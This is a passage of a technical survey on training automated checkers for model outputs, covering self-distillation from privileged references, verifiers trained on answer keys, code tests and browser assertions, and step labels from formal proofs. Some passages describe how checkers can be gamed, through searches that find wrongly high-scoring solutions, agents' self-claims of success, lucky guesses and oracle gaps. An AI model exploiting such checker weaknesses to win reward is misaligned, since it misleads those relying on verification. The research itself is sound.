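Whether a student checker can recover what its teacher was shown depends on the reference. Nobody can work out a payment service's response time from a patch, but a mathematics problem determines its own answer, so a capable enough student could derive it. Hossain and colleagues saw signs of this when they cut off failed solutions partway and let the same model continue. Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it, a gap of 40 points. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 50%, a gap of 17 points.

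### π-Distill and on-policy self-distillation

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from strong models whose owners reveal the model's actions but hide its reasoning. They collected records of DeepSeek-chat-v3.1 succeeding at tasks that involve calling software tools, and turned each record into a hint for a smaller model. The hint was the full list of tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a summary written by the smaller model.

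Their main method, π-Distill, uses one set of weights in two roles. With the hint in its prompt the model acts as the teacher, and without it the model acts as the student. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The teacher attempts a task.
2. The environment gives the attempt a reward between −1 and 1.
3. An update makes well-rewarded attempts more likely, with or without the hint, and keeps the two roles' outputs close to each other.

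Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, so it is large when p often produces outputs that q makes unlikely. The objectives are:

teacher objective = average reward − β · KL(teacher ‖ student)

student objective = average of (student's probability / teacher's probability) × reward − β · KL(teacher ‖ student)

joint objective = α · teacher objective + (1 − α) · student objective

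All the averages are over the teacher's attempts, and the ratio in the second line corrects for the student not having produced them. The first line directly changes only the teacher's behaviour and the second only the student's, but the two roles share weights, so each change also affects the other. At α = 1 the student improves only through the shared weights.

The penalty in the teacher objective addresses the imitation gap by changing the teacher. In the timeout example, a review that cites a 90-second response time is penalized because the student gives that sentence a low probability. The teacher does better with a review that earns the same reward but that the student could also have written. A teacher with fixed weights can't adapt.

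Penaloza and colleagues' other method is on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student makes the attempts, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for what the student wrote:

OPSD objective = average reward of the student's attempts − β · KL(student ‖ teacher)

The student now comes first in the divergence, which makes it a reverse KL penalty. Robert and Qader's (2026) review of the method, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explains that forward KL, with the teacher first, pushes a student to cover everything its teacher might say, while reverse KL pushes it to settle on one option.

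Reverse KL can even distort a simple probability. Suppose the teacher gives A a pass probability of 0.99 and B one of 0.01. Under forward KL, the best student still gives about 0.70. Under the reverse penalty alone, it averages the teacher's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probabilities, and gives 0.86. If the teacher gave 0.999 and 0.001, the student would give 0.94. Whether averaging is harmless for a score therefore depends on the direction of the divergence. The reward term could correct the distortion, but only if it rewards accurate probabilities.

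Penaloza and colleagues tested both methods on travel planning and on simulated customer service for a shop. With Qwen3-8B, both methods clearly beat every alternative they tried, including fine-tuning on the strong model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. Across three models, π-Distill beat the alternatives consistently, and OPSD beat them only in some cases. π-Distill worked best with hints that helped the teacher without pushing its behaviour far from the student's. These tasks suit distillation because a customer-service agent can look up an order number that its teacher read in the hint.

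In mathematics, OPSD usually refers to a simpler procedure without a reward. As Robert and Qader describe it, the student generates a solution of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher, a copy of the model with fixed weights, receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's text. It generates no text and only computes next-token probabilities at every position. Training then reduces the forward KL, averaged over positions, by raising the student's score for each token that has a higher probability under the teacher than under the student, and lowering the others. Most of the experiments below use this procedure or a close variant.

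### Changing what the teacher sees

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied OPSD to five thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The teachers saw full worked solutions. On three sets of contest problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, all five students scored lower than before training. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, while OLMo-7B-Think fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

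A control showed that the worked solution was responsible. Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when Kaur and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-8B to teach it without a solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had the solution. Teachers that saw only the final answer harmed the student less than those that saw everything.

Kaur and colleagues trace the performance loss to moments when a model reconsiders. There, a teacher without the solution raises the probability of words such as "wait" and "maybe", while a teacher with the solution lowers it. The trained students used these words less and stopped sooner, which hurt performance most when they had room for long reasoning.

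This explanation is in dispute. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found the same pressure against reconsidering both in training runs that improved the student and in runs that harmed it (*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*). Relaxing the pressure barely changed how often students used the words.

Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six kinds of reference, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, all giving the same answer. They compared teachers that saw each kind with a teacher that saw no reference. This control matters because Qwen3 models can switch thinking on or off, and many OPSD experiments pair a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly. Such a student can gain from the teacher's thinking mode even if the reference doesn't help.

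*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) ran a similar control on three sizes of Qwen3, but tested the students with thinking off. In *DOPD*, a Qwen3-8B teacher trained Qwen3-1.7B with various hints written by GPT-5.4, and the tests included LiveBench, a general benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points the reference added or removed compared with training without one.

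| Teacher → student | What the teacher saw | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-1.7B (Kaur and colleagues) | Worked solution | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → itself (Zhang and colleagues) | Final answer | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → itself (Zhang and colleagues) | Full reasoning trace | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → itself (Zhang and colleagues) | Polished solution | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B → itself, early in training (Zhang and colleagues) | Full reasoning trace | +2.0 |
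| Qwen3-1.7B → itself (Qiu and Agarwal) | Worked solution | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B → itself (Qiu and Agarwal) | Worked solution | −15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B → itself (Qiu and Agarwal) | Worked solution | −8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-1.7B (*DOPD*) | Final answer | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-1.7B (*DOPD*) | Hints for each step, with the working | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-1.7B (*DOPD*) | Hints for each step, without the working | +10.4 |

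The 95% intervals for both +0.6 results include zero, as does the one for Qiu and Agarwal's smallest model. The interval for the polished solution runs from 0.2 to 2.4, but the gain is no longer significant after a correction for testing six kinds of reference. SmolLM3's gain came partway through a run, and by the end every version of the student was below its starting point.

Qiu and Agarwal found large losses only with thinking off. With thinking on, the differences between their teachers were small and mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern: their full-trace student was slightly ahead of the control with thinking on, but 10.8 points behind when it had to answer directly. Part of that difference came from length, since the better students wrote longer answers and lost their lead when graded on only the first 4,000 tokens.

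The large gain in *DOPD* came from hints that broke a problem into steps but left the student to carry them out. Ordinary distillation with the same hints might gain less, because *DOPD* also varies the training signal from token to token and uses a copy of the student that sees the hints. In a related experiment described by Robert and Qader, Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher the student's own solution with only the faulty steps corrected. The students scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher saw the standard solution. The standard solution had shifted the teacher's predictions throughout the text, including at steps that were already correct.

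In other experiments, it hardly mattered whether the teacher saw the right solution or a solution to an unrelated problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over five models, which scored 49.6% on contest mathematics before training. Students scored 50.5% when their teacher saw the right solution, 48.9% when it saw the unrelated one, and only 45.9% when it saw the correct final answer. With longer training texts, students scored 48.6% with the right solution and 48.5% with the unrelated one.

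Li and colleagues then gave some teachers wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% after training with correct answers and 42.2% after training with answers altered by a fixed rule. In Zhang and colleagues' control, training with wrong answers also improved on the untrained model, by 1.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for training with no reference.

The teachers could use a correct solution. Qiu and Agarwal picked problems that each model had failed 12 times in a row and let it try again. With the solution in the prompt, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 64% of attempts, compared with 1% without it and 2% with the solution to a different problem. Seeing the solution helps a teacher write its own, but much less of that information reaches a student when the teacher scores the student's text token by token.

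Robert and Qader warn against reading much into small differences on these benchmarks. A typical contest set has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer in a single pass moves the score by more than three points. Qwen models can also improve after training on random signals, but some other model families don't. The studies here average over several attempts per problem, but most of their students are small Qwen3 models.

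Researchers can also use an answer key to choose which of a student's attempts to train on. Hossain and colleagues found that about 70% of training in standard OPSD used solutions that never reached a correct answer, where the imitation gap was largest. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem and trains on the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a worked solution. OASIS raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for standard OPSD, but it required sampling many more attempts.

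### Distilling a judge

Almost all of these students solve problems or use tools, but Wu and Raghunathan's method directly turns a reference-guided judge into a reference-free one. Controlled comparisons like those above are scarce for judges, so applying the lessons from solvers to checkers is an inference.

Distillation would have to make up for the advantage that a reference answer gives a judge. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small checker that saw the reference answers had an AUROC of 0.983 on 104,160 answers to competition mathematics problems, and a general model without the references had 0.871. The two judges were different models, so the references may not explain the whole difference.

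Distillation probably can't close much of that gap by improving judgement alone. In the formula from Chen and colleagues, a reference-free judge's AUROC depends on c, the share of problems it can solve. For free-form answers, where there are very many possible wrong ones, the formula reduces to

AUROC = 1/2 + c/2

An AUROC of 0.871 then corresponds to solving 74% of problems, and 0.983 to solving 97%. These figures are rough because the scores pool easy and hard problems, but they suggest that the student would have to become a much better solver to match a judge with the answer key. Distillation has more room to help with errors that a quick local check exposes, which the formula leaves out.

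A teacher with the reference may also be a poor critic of reasoning. Qiu and Agarwal took 200 faulty solutions for each model size and cut each one off at two points, once before the error and once after it. They then asked the teacher whether the reasoning so far was correct. When shown the worked solution, the teachers flagged only 13% to 26% of the pieces that contained the error, and the two larger models did worse than they had without it. Between 3% and 21% of responses had no readable verdict and were counted as wrong, which accounts for some of the failures.

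On another set of faulty solutions, the same models used the reference to reach a valid solution in 75% to 89% of attempts. They could do this without noticing the error, perhaps because they had started again from the reference. Comparing a final answer with an answer key is easy, but the key does not show which step fails in an argument that differs from the reference. A developer who wants to distil explanations should first test whether the teacher can find errors.

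The student should learn only from explanations that it could support from its own inputs. For example, the patch can show that a loop skips the last item in a list, but not how long the payment service takes to respond. Following Weihs and colleagues, a developer could train an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's comments without access to the test log, and drop the comments it cannot predict. That filter would also remove some comments that are difficult but learnable, so it would need tuning.

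To test whether showing the teacher the reference helps, a developer could train three reference-free checkers on the same tasks. The first would learn from verdicts alone, the second from explanations by a teacher that saw the reference, and the third from explanations by the same teacher without it. If the second and third performed equally well on new tasks, any advantage over the first would have come from learning to write explanations, not from the reference. A developer can also avoid imitation by letting the checker write its own explanations and rewarding it when its verdict agrees with the oracle.

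## Checkers trained on answer keys and program execution

A checker can learn from an oracle without imitating a teacher. A developer samples attempts at checkable tasks, records the oracle's verdict on each, and trains a model to predict that verdict from the task and the attempt alone. Later work has kept this method but drawn more detailed training signals from the same oracles.

### The basic recipe

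Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the recipe to GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 language models, mainly at 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and worked in three steps:

1. Train a generator on written solutions to 7,500 problems, stopping after two passes so that its solutions stay varied.
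2. Sample 100 solutions to each of these problems, and label a solution correct if its final answer matches the key.
3. Train a checker for one pass over the labelled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

The procedure turns 7,500 answers into 750,000 labelled solutions. On new problems, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the checker scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

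The checker did not help when it was trained on few problems. Cobbe and colleagues think this was because it memorised the answers before it learned anything general about sound reasoning. A checker that has memorised 18 as the answer to a problem can label all 100 solutions to it without assessing the reasoning. Training the checker to predict correctness after every token, rather than only at the end, reduced this overfitting.

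A large generator with a small checker did much better than a small generator with a large checker. Cobbe and colleagues think this suggests that checkers often rely on coarse heuristics to separate a generator's good solutions from its bad ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because a larger generator also produces more correct solutions for the checker to choose from.

With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the checker scores highly, a problem that affects any system selected by a checker's scores.

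### Step labels from final answers

A final answer gives one label for a whole solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used the same answer key to label each step. A model called the completer finishes a partial solution N times, and they defined two labels for its latest step:

soft label = completions that reach the correct answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

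A customer buys 12 pens at £3 each and gets £6 off the bill. The correct answer is £30, but a solution contains the step "12 × 3 = 38". Seven of eight completions continue from 38 and answer £32. The eighth recalculates the product and answers £30. The wrong step gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a correct step from which all eight completions succeed.

Extra completions make this error more likely. If the completer repairs a wrong step 10% of the time, the step gets a good hard label after N completions with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for N = 4, 57% for N = 8 and 97% for N = 32. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 but less accurate at higher N, which they attribute to false positives.

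Soft labels avoid that problem but can still fail to distinguish a wrong step from a difficult one. A weak completer might succeed only once in eight attempts from a correct step in a hard problem, which gives the same label of 0.125. The label measures a particular model's chance of finishing correctly from that point, so it depends on the completer. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger completers, and much worse ones when they removed the problems being labeled from the completer's training data.

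They trained their checker on hard labels with N = 8 and scored each solution by its weakest step. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 256 candidate solutions for each problem.

| Generator | Most common answer | Checker trained on outcome labels | Checker trained on step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
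| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, step labels added only 0.7 to 1.4 points over outcome labels. On MATH, the automatic labels also produced a better checker than PRM800K, a set of step labels written by people. But Wang and colleagues had four times as much data, and their examples were more like the solutions under test than the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were, so the result doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate.

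### WebLoop

For web pages, the oracle can be a program that clicks through the page in a browser. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to train WebLoop, a single model with three roles. The generator writes a page from a description and a list of requirements, the critic reviews the page, and the refiner rewrites it using the review.

The critic reads the requirements and the page's source code but not the browser results, which affect only its reward during training. It marks each explicit requirement as satisfied or not satisfied and proposes a fix for each failure.

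Meng and colleagues built 2,880 training tasks in 21 fields, such as online shopping and office software. The average task has 5.5 explicit requirements and 6.4 implicit ones, such as keeping data consistent after an edit. It also has 28 assertions about how the page should respond to particular actions. On 300 sampled interactions, the automatic verdicts matched those of two human reviewers 88% and 90% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

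A page earns

page reward = 0.50 T + 0.25 Rₑ + 0.25 Rᵢ

where T measures whether the prescribed interactions work, and Rₑ and Rᵢ are the shares of explicit and implicit requirements that the page meets. For each task, the generator writes three pages. Of those that run but are imperfect, training takes the one with the median reward. The critic writes three reviews of this page, and the refiner writes three new pages from each review.

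The critic's first reward, D, measures diagnosis:

D = share of failed requirements it flags + share of satisfied requirements it clears − 1

Suppose a page fails two of its six explicit requirements. A critic that flags one of the two failures and clears three of the four satisfied requirements gets D = 0.5 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.25. Clearing everything or flagging everything gives 0, so the critic gains nothing by always giving the more common verdict. If the page satisfies all its requirements or fails all of them, D is twice the critic's accuracy minus 1.

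The second reward, H, measures helpfulness:

H = mean reward of the three rewritten pages − reward of the reviewed page

If the reviewed page earned 0.40 and the rewrites earn 0.52, 0.47 and 0.36, H is 0.05. Reviews with the same D can have different effects. Meng and colleagues describe two reviews of a petition page that gave identical verdicts and so had the same D, 0.75. Only one review identified the error that disabled signing, and only the rewrite based on that review fixed it.

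Under H, a review that makes the page worse can still have a positive advantage if the other two reviews make it even worse. Training uses the group formula for advantages, which compares the three reviews of a page with one another, so the reviewed page's own reward cancels out.

For the first 15 updates, which cover 960 tasks, the critic's reward is D alone. After that it is H + 0.2D. H is noisy early in training because it depends on how well the refiner follows advice, whereas D comes directly from the browser's verdicts.

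Meng and colleagues tested the resulting models on WebRise, whose test format the training tasks follow, and on WebGen-Bench, which has 101 websites and its own evaluation procedure. The table gives scores out of 100 for versions of Qwen3.5-9B before and after one round of review and rewriting.

| Training | WebRise, first page | WebRise, rewritten | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, rewritten |
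|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
| Generator only | 36.9 | – | 23.0 | – |
| Generator and refiner, no critic | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Generator first, then critic and refiner | 35.2 | 40.1 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| All roles, critic rewarded by D | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| All roles, critic rewarded by H | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| All roles, H + 0.2D from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
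| WebLoop | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

WebLoop's rewritten pages scored 11.3 and 15.4 points higher than the untrained model's first pages. Part of that gain needed no training, since the untrained model's pages also improved when it reviewed and rewrote them. With Qwen3.5-27B, reviewing and rewriting without training accounted for about three-fifths of the total gain on both benchmarks.

WebLoop scored 1.5 points higher on WebRise and 12.2 points higher on WebGen-Bench than the version that trained only the generator and refiner. Most of this advantage was present in the first pages, before the critic had reviewed anything. Rewriting added 4.4 points on WebRise and 4.1 on WebGen-Bench without a critic, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 in WebLoop. Because the three roles share weights, learning to find faults may have taught the model to avoid them. WebLoop's better first pages also left less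 to fix, so these differences may understate the value of its reviews.

To separate the critic's effect from that of the first pages, Meng and colleagues also saved the model after 20, 30 and 45 updates, then combined a critic from one stage with a generator and refiner from another. With the generator and refiner fixed, later critics always led to better rewritten pages. The reviews themselves had therefore improved, although the later critics had also had more practice at writing pages. The scores measure the quality of the pages, not how often the critic's verdicts were right.

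### Judging patches without running them

Developers of coding agents use similar checkers to avoid setting up a working test environment for every project. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one on 2,636 records of agents' attempts, half of them successful according to the projects' tests. When the checker picked the attempt it rated highest out of 16, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. Perfect selection would have solved 42.8%, so the checker achieved about half of the possible gain.

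Researchers call such checkers execution-free because they run no code themselves, but their input can still contain the results of running code. Pan and colleagues' checker reads the agent's commands and their output, so if the agent ran a test that failed, the failure appears in the checker's input.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these records matter. Its agent solved 34.4% of the same problems in one attempt. Choosing among 26 attempts raised this to 42.8% with a checker that read the patch and the full record, but only to 37.6% with one that read the patch alone. In one incorrect attempt that the full-record checker accepted, the agent's own claims of success had the most weight in the verdict. A design document also comes with its author's confident explanations, but without any command output.

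Jain and colleagues also trained a model to write and run new tests for each problem. Choosing the patch that passed the most tests solved 43.7% of problems, about the same as the checker. Many patches tied because, for most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. A combined method, which tests only the patches the checker scores highest and uses the checker's scores to break ties, solved 51.0%.

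Shum and colleagues combined their checker with the projects' own tests in reinforcement learning. With s as the checker's score, from 0 to 1, an attempt earns

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish.

A failing patch can't get a higher reward than a passing one, but the checker can rank failing patches that tests alone would score equally. An agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone.

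Training on the checker's scores alone led to faster progress at first but a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, agents trained on the checker alone performed within 1.3 points of those trained on tests alone. Agents trained with a poorly calibrated checker, whose scores did not match the real chance of success, scored only half to two-thirds as high. Calibration improved with more training data. The average gap between score and success rate was 0.481 with 500 training examples, about seven times the gap with 100,000.

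The checker in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes two to four questions about a fix, sends other agents to search the codebase for answers, and then gives a verdict. Zeng and colleagues trained it on investigations by a teacher model, keeping only those whose verdict matched the test results. Its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier trained checker.

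However, Dockerless is also given the engineers' own fix, which makes it a reference-based checker, so the comparison doesn't show how much the investigation contributed. Training an agent with rewards from Dockerless raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 62.0%, close to the 62.4% achieved with real tests. Rewards from the best earlier checker left the score at 60.6%.

Working out by hand what code will do remains hard even with extra information. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), agents could read the engineers' fix, the tests and the whole codebase, but they sometimes guessed wrongly what a function did instead of tracing it, or noticed a real difference between patches and wrongly dismissed it.

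### Errors inherited from the oracle

A checker learns to predict its oracle's verdicts, including the wrong ones. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. A patch changed how Django escapes special characters but left out a change that code for processing URLs needed later on. The patch still passed every test, because the tests examined only the escaped text.

*UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited passing patches and overturned 26.8% of them by finding inputs on which they behaved differently from the engineers' fix. That figure may be too high, since a patch can differ from the fix on an unusual input and still be acceptable.

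The effect on a checker depends on which faults the tests miss. Let p be the true probability that a patch is correct, given its text, and suppose that the tests pass a share r of incorrect patches at random. The checker then learns to output

p + (1 − p)r

With r at 0.2, a patch with a 0.3 probability of being correct gets a score of 0.44, and one with a 0.8 probability gets 0.84. The scores are too high, but their order is unchanged, so best-of-N still picks the same patches.

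Missing tests cause systematic errors instead. If no test covers the URL code, every patch that omits the later change can pass. For those patches r is 1, so the checker learns to score them at 1 regardless of p. More training data makes it more confident in the error. The checker can still have a good AUROC on new patches if the same kind of tests supplied the verdicts, so finding the problem requires auditing the oracle.

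Tests can also be too strict. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real projects are often overly specific or unrelated to the reported issue. A checker trained on them learns to reject valid solutions that differ from the engineers' own.

A related problem is that training with WebLoop's diagnosis reward can discourage the critic from reporting real faults that no assertion covers. WebLoop instructs the critic to look for unstated constraints, such as handling invalid input, and to mark a requirement as unsatisfied if the page violates one. If the critic does this for a fault that the assertions miss, the requirement still counts as satisfied in the browser, and D falls.

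Answer keys have a different weakness, which is that solutions with flawed reasoning are labelled correct if they end in the right answer. Suppose 40% of solutions reason correctly and the rest guess. With two equally likely answers, half of the guesses succeed, so 43% of the solutions labelled correct are lucky guesses. With four, the share is 27%, and it is close to zero when the answer could be any of thousands of numbers.

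Unsound shortcuts can succeed more often than guesses. For example, a solver might check a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and assume that it always holds. If the pattern holds in most training problems, the shortcut usually gets a good label and the checker learns to accept it. Labeling each step by whether completions from it reach the right answer does not help, because completions from the shortcut also tend to reach it. In a proof, the same shortcut is an error that a proof checker would reject.

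Some qualities do not affect the oracle's label. A clear patch and one that duplicates 200 lines of code get the same label if both pass.

A checker trained on these labels may still favour one of the two patches. If patches with duplicated code happened to pass more often in the training data, the checker can learn to prefer duplication. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that execution-free checkers are sometimes sensitive to stylistic patterns unrelated to whether the code works. A reviewer of design documents has to judge how easy a system will be to understand and change, and pass or fail labels are not direct evidence of either.

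## Checkers trained on formal proofs and planted errors

Checking solutions only against an answer key lets through unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it does not show where a faulty solution goes wrong. Developers can easily locate errors by having software check each step of a formal proof, or by inserting a mistake into correct work and recording its position. Either way, the training material differs from the work the checker will later judge.

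### Labelling steps with a solver

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, trained checkers on formal solutions and tested them on reasoning in ordinary language. Their method, FoVer, uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose a problem gives the premises A → B ("if A, then B"), B → C and A, and asks whether C follows. A model answers yes and writes two steps:

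1. A → B and A, therefore B.
2. B and A → B, therefore C.

A step is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. FoVer therefore gives Z3 the premises of each step together with the opposite of its conclusion. Since A → B means the same as "not A, or B", the formulas are

step 1: (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B

step 2: B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C

The first formula requires A to be true, which forces B to be true and contradicts ¬B. Z3 finds no case that satisfies it, so step 1 is correct. The second formula holds when A and B are true and C is false, so step 2 is incorrect. The model cited A → B where it needed B → C. C does follow from the original premises, so comparing only the final answer with an answer key would have missed the error.

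For arithmetic, Kamoi and colleagues had a model restate school word problems as theorems and write proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so to test a single step, they marked all the other steps with a keyword that makes Isabelle accept them without proof. A step that follows properly from an earlier mistake can therefore count as correct.

The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Logic solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B supply half of the steps, and Isabelle proofs by Qwen supply the other half. Kamoi and colleagues trained each of these two models to output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. FoVer needs one model call per solution to label the steps, while estimating labels from repeated completions takes several calls per step.

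### From formal steps to ordinary reasoning

The main test was ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in ordinary language in which people had marked the first faulty step. Training on formal steps raised Llama's mean AUROC from 0.674 to 0.773 and Qwen's from 0.759 to 0.858. The gains were about as large on olympiad-level problems as on school problems, although the Isabelle proofs covered only school-level arithmetic. The baselines were the same models before any training as checkers, so some of the gain may come from practice at labelling steps.

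Kamoi and colleagues also had the checkers choose among seven solutions to each problem. On four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose by only 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. The next table gives accuracy on six benchmarks that differ more from the training tasks.

| Benchmark | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (whether one text implies another) | 26.4% | 30.0% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
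| HANS (the same, with misleading wording) | 69.2% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro-NoMath (academic subjects) | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Working out when someone was free | 90.4% | 97.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 90.0% | 96.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Sorting words | 41.6% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| Average | 62.4% | 67.7% | 64.0% | 64.9% |

Llama's gains are statistically significant on four of the six benchmarks, but none of Qwen's are. Even so, FoVer compares well with older training data. Three existing Qwen checkers, trained on solutions to mathematics or coding problems, averaged 62.7% to 63.7% on these benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model.

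Most of these tasks are closer to formal logic than their subjects suggest. In all but MMLU-Pro-NoMath, the question contains nearly everything needed to judge the answer, and the checker has to confirm that each step follows. MMLU-Pro-NoMath also requires outside knowledge, and Llama did slightly worse on it after training. Judging a design document requires both checking the reasoning and outside knowledge, because the reviewer has to know how databases and networks behave under load.

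The benefit was also smaller for a stronger starting model. Qwen 3 4B, which is newer than the other two, improved from 86.5% to 87.2% on average over five benchmarks, but fell from 93.2% to 91.6% on one of them, GSM8K.

To see which training task mattered, Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama on each one separately. Its average over the same five benchmarks rose from 75.3% to 79.4% with logic alone, 80.4% with Isabelle proofs alone and 80.8% with both. Training on both was best for the three tasks unlike either source. On GSM8K, however, Isabelle proofs alone gave 90.4% and both gave 88.4%, and on a logic benchmark, logic alone gave 46.0% and both gave 41.2%. A developer who wants a checker for unfamiliar work may therefore do better with several kinds of oracle, even if this lowers scores on the tasks those oracles cover.

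Formal labels can also make a checker too strict. One solution in the tests rounded 245/45, or 5.444…, to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between two limits. The rounding could not affect the answer, but FoVer's Llama checker scored the step at 0.68, compared with 1.00 from the untrained model. A solution's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a few harmless approximations can make a correct solution score lower than a faulty one.

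Kamoi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which learning to write formal logic did little to improve models' ordinary reasoning. They suggest that judging transfers better because a checker answers "correct" or "incorrect" whether it reads symbols or sentences, while a model trained to write formal proofs may shift towards formal output on every task. They did not test this explanation directly.

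### Proofs written in two languages

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) avoided the change of language by training their checker on proofs written in sentences. They asked Claude models to prove about 17,800 theorems and to pair every sentence of each proof with a formal step for the proof assistant Lean. The models saw no output from Lean, so they could not repair their mistakes, and the data contain errors they made while trying to succeed. Lean then checked the formal steps. The first step to fail and all later steps were labelled "incorrect", and the checker trained only on the sentences and labels.

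Lean checks only the formal step, which can fail even when the natural-language sentence paired with it is sound. Claude Opus 5 audited 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found no error in 20. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed every proof in which another model had attributed the first failure to the formal code. In each of the two largest classes of error they kept, Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. An exact oracle can therefore produce many wrong labels when a model links its formal language to the natural language the checker reads.

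The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps. The checker earns a reward of

0.7 × (share of correct steps it clears × share of incorrect steps it flags) + 0.3 if its overall verdict is right

on a proof with an error. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the checker flags only the sixth, it earns 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. Flagging everything or clearing everything makes the product zero if the proof contains both kinds of step.

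Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B this way and another with the same method on PRM800K's human labels. Each benchmark in the table has its own measure, scored out of 100.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
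| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Checkers trained on human labels did better than those trained on formal labels on only one benchmark, ProcessBench, where the solutions are short and resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas Lean rejects any gap. As in the rounding example, a checker trained on formal labels learns the formal standard of rigour.

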